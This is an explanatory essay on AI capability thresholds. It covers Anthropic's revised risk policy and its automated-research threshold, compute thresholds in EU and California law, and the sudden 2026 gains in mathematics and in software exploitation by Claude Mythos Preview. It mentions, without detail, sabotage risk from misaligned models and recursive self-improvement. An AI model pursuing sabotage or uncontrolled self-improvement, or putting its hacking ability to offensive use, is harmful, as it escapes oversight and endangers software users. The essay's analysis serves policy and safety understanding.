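Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They point out that the old promise was always conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, since doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. They would rather have an honest policy than a strict one that the company would not follow.

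But they also expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The new transparency doesn't fully make up for this. Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to remove from the public reports.

### A threshold for automated AI research

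The thresholds for automated AI research have been even harder to apply. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's next threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

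Version 3.0 removed that threshold two weeks later but kept a higher one, for AI that could compress two years of past progress into one. Anthropic revised the definition of the higher threshold in April and again in July. A company now meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if progress in AI doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend is likely to bring even greater acceleration.

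A doubling here means two years' progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms normally multiply effective compute by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81. Anthropic compares the pace of progress with both the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI and the pace it would expect without such help. If AI doubled the speed of research while other causes halved it, overall progress would stay the same and the company would not have met the threshold.

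In a February report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress by a factor of less than two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

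METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that after reading METR's later findings, Ajeya Cotra, who also works there, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

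No available measurement can distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. One index of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

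On 9 November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks. The next day, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the two statements are compatible. The system card covers one existing model, while the prospectus relies on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The policy allows a decision based on expected progress.

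Basing the decision on expectations allows it to be made earlier, because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But an expectation is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when it expected it.

The factor of two is a policy benchmark, but Anthropic uses it to detect something closer to a real tipping point, the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement". Progress could double in speed and then slow down, if research got harder faster than AI got better at it. It could also become self-accelerating before its speed had doubled. The requirement that the trend should lead to more acceleration comes closer to testing whether progress sustains itself, but it is also the part of the definition that depends most on judgement.

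### False confidence and moving lines

Some critics object that a threshold implies more knowledge than anyone has. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, made a version of this argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). They argued that a test can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability but can't reliably show that it has no more, because users may later find better ways to draw it out.

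A model that succeeds on 10% of its single attempts would succeed 65% of the time if it had ten independent attempts at each task and a way to recognise a correct answer. Testing it with single attempts would therefore place it well below a 50% threshold that it could exceed with repeated attempts. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques of this kind, although it thought the resulting error was probably small.

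This is a strong objection to treating a model below the threshold as safe, but a weaker one to using thresholds at all, because a company can respond to uncertain tests by acting early, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Acting early is harder when the safeguards are more expensive or would delay a release.

Vague definitions also let a company reinterpret a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, calls the High threshold for hacking "pretty vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need that its safeguards against misuse were sufficient.

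The clearest reason for suspicion is that Anthropic removed its entry-level researcher threshold just as it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed it. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned AI. Version 3.0 dropped this requirement. In Anthropic's defence, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, without waiting to be certain that the model had crossed the threshold. It also had plausible technical reasons for its later revisions. The April revision clarified that the threshold concerned the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers, which can double without doubling the pace of progress.

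Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's threshold definitions have changed from simple statements to more specific ones. A specific definition is harder to reinterpret, but the company and its critics can disagree about each added condition. For automated research, they can dispute the baseline, the size of the speed-up, how much of it AI caused and whether it will continue.

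Anthropic's November 2026 announcement is evidence against the simplest form of this criticism, since the company declared that it had met a threshold when it could have kept calling the evidence uncertain. But the declaration was easier to make than it would have been a year earlier, because it no longer implied a pause. This fits Williams and Freund's view that the old policy discouraged such admissions. Crossing the threshold also changes less without a pause. Anthropic plans to keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development, run ambitious security research and test its models more systematically for misaligned behaviour, but it can continue building more capable models while it does so.

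### Why a fixed line can still help

A threshold can be useful even if nothing changes abruptly at that point. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build and a dangerous ability grows by a small amount each month. No single month's increase seems large enough to justify starting, so a company could keep postponing the work until the ability was already dangerous. If the company has promised to have the safeguard ready at a certain level, it can estimate when a model will reach that level and start a year earlier. Steven Lade and colleagues made a similar argument for limits on damage to ecosystems.

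Anthropic describes its policy as a "forcing function" that made safeguards a requirement for launching new models. The company developed more accurate classifiers for dangerous biological content in order to meet its ASL-3 standard. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies built similar classifiers. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help convince governments and other companies of the danger, but this largely failed because the company's own uncertainty made its public case weak.

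A company can also respond to a threshold without applying its safeguards everywhere. Anthropic's threshold led it to build biological classifiers, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not cover chats with its contractors from May 2025, when the company introduced them, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report.

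### Compute thresholds in law

Developers' frameworks have also influenced legislation. The European Union, California and New York now require the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Lawmakers often use the amount of computation in training to decide which models or companies the rules cover.

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. A California law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations therefore meets the EU threshold but not the California one. The tenfold difference suggests that neither threshold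 marks the point at which models become dangerous.

Both thresholds are policy benchmarks. European law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but a developer can argue that its model does not, and the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does. The term "systemic risk" obscures this by suggesting that a model becomes dangerous once its training passes the threshold.

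Compute is nevertheless a practical way to choose which models to examine. A developer can estimate it before training begins, while nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. A compute threshold also spares small companies from rules meant for a few large ones. Its main weakness is that developers can train a more capable model with the same amount of computation every year. Patel and Han's figures for better data and better training methods imply that training became about 44 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, about three and a half years after a model was trained with 10^25 operations, a developer could match it with a tenth as many. The rate for the largest models may differ, but a fixed legal threshold will miss increasingly capable models. It also doesn't count the computation that a model uses to answer questions.

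### A tipping point in society

Legal and company thresholds both apply to one model or one developer at a time. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes an "accumulative" scenario that these thresholds would not capture, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some shock causes an irreversible collapse.

This resembles a climate tipping point more closely than a capability threshold does. AI's accumulated harms would make society easier to tip, as rising pressure does to the system in the two-state model. This is a hypothesis about how a collapse could happen, and nobody has measured the feedbacks or located a threshold. But if she is right, the combined effect of many models could push society towards a collapse even if every model stayed below its own capability threshold.

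## Sudden gains in mathematics and hacking in 2026

Two developments in 2026 are hard to reconcile with the view that AI always improves smoothly, which someone may adopt after seeing several claimed thresholds fail. AI systems started solving famous open problems in mathematics at an unprecedented rate, and Anthropic built a model so good at hacking that the company gave only selected organisations access to it.

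### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a blog post by djbinder (2026), ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. Fewer than 32 were resolved between 1992 and 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The earlier average was less than one a year, so chance might explain the year with four, but not 32 in six months.

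Mentions measure fame, which is only loosely related to difficulty. But many capable people have usually tried and failed to solve a famous problem, so these 32 were probably not easy problems that nobody had tried.

Many of the year's results appeared on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls that day perhaps the biggest in the history of mathematics. The papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

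The most surprising result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spaced. It states that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out only a thin, narrowing band of other values. OpenAI's model ruled out all values above 7/8. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". On 20 November, 45 days after OpenAI's result, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models.

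The counts don't support the explanation that the burst came from AI mastering a single kind of problem, such as finding a counterexample to a general claim. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues put the share in OpenAI's release at 21%.

### How a steady rise can produce a burst

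AI can solve a burst of problems even if its ability rises steadily. Suppose its mathematical ability rises by 14 points every six months, and it solves every problem whose difficulty is at or below its ability. A benchmark has 100 questions, one at each difficulty level from 41 to 140. A separate list has 100 open problems whose difficulties follow a bell curve centred on 100, with about two-thirds of them between 90 and 110.

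| Half-year | Ability | Benchmark questions solved | Open problems solved | New since last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 28 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 82 | 42 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 96 | 56 | 34 | 30 |
| 4 | 110 | 70 | 84 | 50 |
| 5 | 124 | 84 | 99 | 15 |

The benchmark score rises by 14 from each row to the next. AI solves almost none of the listed open problems for a year, then solves 30 within six months. The number of new solutions drops in the last row, although ability is still rising at the same rate, because AI has already solved most of the list. Fewer new solutions in mathematics after 2026 would therefore be poor evidence that AI had stopped improving.

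Real open problems may cluster in this way, because the easy ones leave the list as soon as somebody solves them. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that anyone can invent endless open problems, but that most are either too easy or too far beyond known techniques to teach anybody much. The problems that mathematicians choose to work on should then lie mostly in a band just beyond human reach. But the band can't be very narrow, because OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and only 372 of them (9%) are in the release.

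The timing also depended on when somebody tried the problems. The results took an average of about three hours of computation each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, the whole set of 4,000 cost between $400,000 and $4 million, a small sum for OpenAI. A company that tries thousands of problems at once and publishes the answers together will produce a burst of results, even if the model could have solved some of the problems months earlier. The result on the Riemann hypothesis was an exception because it did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took far more computation.

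The example shows that steady progress could have caused the burst, but so could a leap in ability. If the open problems were spread as evenly as the benchmark questions, a 30-point jump in ability would mean that 30 of them would be solved in half a year. Distinguishing between the two explanations therefore requires a measure of ability that is independent of the number of solutions.

### Mathematics benchmarks before the burst

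AI systems' scores on tests with graded questions had been climbing for two years. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, one point short of a gold medal. In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold.

FrontierMath, a harder set of questions from Epoch AI, is closer to research mathematics. The best models solved less than 2% of it when it appeared in November 2024. A month later, OpenAI reported about 25% for an unreleased version of o3, though Epoch AI measured about 10% for the version released in 2025. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 40% for GPT-5.2. The scores were uneven, but they had risen substantially before the wave of famous solutions began.

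Models had also solved a few open problems before the burst. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, solved one of the many that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. By then, Epoch AI had built a new benchmark entirely from unsolved research problems. Anyone who watched only the most famous problems would have missed these signs.

AI ability probably also grew faster in 2026, since OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall more quickly in February. The sudden gains therefore seem to have had at least three causes: the problems were similarly difficult, people suddenly put a lot of effort into solving them, and ability grew somewhat faster. The available data don't show how much each contributed.

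### A jump in exploiting software flaws

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company cited a leap in hacking ability and gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software. Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several hacking tests and its launch had not led to a catastrophe.

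Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on AI's ability to find software flaws and, separately, its ability to exploit known ones. To measure exploitation, it combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. Models' scores on this index had risen roughly linearly since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). Its April score was at the level the trend implied for November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

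The sceptics' comparisons were partly flawed because some of the early scores came from an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability. Scores on several of the tests were also near the maximum, which left little room for a better model to stand out. The difference became clear on newer and harder tests. Tests that are too easy can hide a real jump in ability, just as all-or-nothing marking can make steady progress look like a jump.

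The gain in finding flaws is much less certain. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so people were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined.

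An attacker must both find a flaw and exploit it, so a jump in the weaker ability can greatly increase the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose a model finds a usable flaw in 80% of attempts but can exploit only 5% of the flaws it finds, so it completes 4% of its attacks. If it becomes able to exploit 50% of them, it completes 40% of its attacks, even though it is no better at finding flaws.

Mythos Preview was a large step in AI hacking, which was already advancing fast. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports continued improvement on self-contained hacking challenges and a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, describes another notable jump two months earlier, with Claude Opus 4.6.

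Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend also depends on what one plots it against. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that it did not, given its larger size and the time since the previous model, but he counts developers' renewed ability to build larger models as a separate break. The date matters to defenders who have a fixed amount of time to repair software, and measured by date, the hacking ability arrived early.

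The jump did not extend to everything the models could do. In June, METR (2026) tested the next version, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved before. METR nevertheless judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. Epoch AI found Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking, so the April jump looks more like a one-time gain than the start of faster progress.

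### Task length as a continuous series

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its best-known measure of AI progress, which covers many software tasks at once. Human experts do each task, and METR uses their average time as the measure of its difficulty. An AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a smooth curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

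GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. It didn't have an even chance on every task of about that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated how fast the horizon had been doubling up to August 2025. The most recent figure is from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

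| Period | Doubling time | Growth over a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Latest estimate, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Growth sped up over several years, with no single turning point. Greenblatt had thought larger training runs might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but there was no very large jump. By November 2026, according to Faisal, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

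Smooth progress can still arrive sooner than expected, even for people who follow this curve closely. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. Less than two months later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, already half of her year-end forecast, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

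The individual estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The series was therefore least reliable around the time of the jump in hacking. METR has since added much longer tasks, but it explained in a March note (METR, 2026) that the choice of tasks alone often makes estimates uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so a horizon estimated at 40 hours could be as low as 20 or as high as 80.

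The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. If every estimate of how long a task takes humans were too short by a factor of two, horizons of 5 and 40 hours would become 10 and 80, which is still an eightfold rise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data treating the human times as uncertain. Individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that grew with task length could still distort the growth rate, for instance if METR's more skilled experts had done the harder tasks.

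Doubling the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. A model improving at a steady rate would pass through that range quickly, so its time horizon would seem to jump. This can't explain the gains of 2026, because horizons were already far above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises more regularly with task length.

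A series that averages over many tasks will also hide a jump in any one of them. Jumps may have appeared in mathematics and hacking because a computer can often check whether a proof is valid or an exploit works, which makes it easy to reward a model for success during training. Models do much worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

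### Sudden abilities and gradual effects

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change society gradually, over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. Developers have to turn new methods into useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work, which involves training, regulation and deciding who is liable for mistakes. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work to suit them.

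Several findings from late 2026 fit this view. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was widening. Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

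The mathematics results have also had little effect outside mathematics so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. He expects some of the ideas to prove useful once people understand them, which is the kind of delay Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

However, the effects came quickly where there was little to reorganise. Santens thinks mathematical research will now have to undergo a "massive transformation". Within two months of the Mythos announcement, software companies had to handle more than three times the usual number of serious flaws. Epoch AI expects that if everyone had such a model, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

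Others now expect a far more sudden change. After METR reported in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it will compound is very uncertain, since research may get harder faster than AI improves. But slow adoption is a weaker reason to doubt this forecast than it is for most industries, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready. This feedback loop could run for many cycles while hospitals and courts were still deciding how to use the first version.
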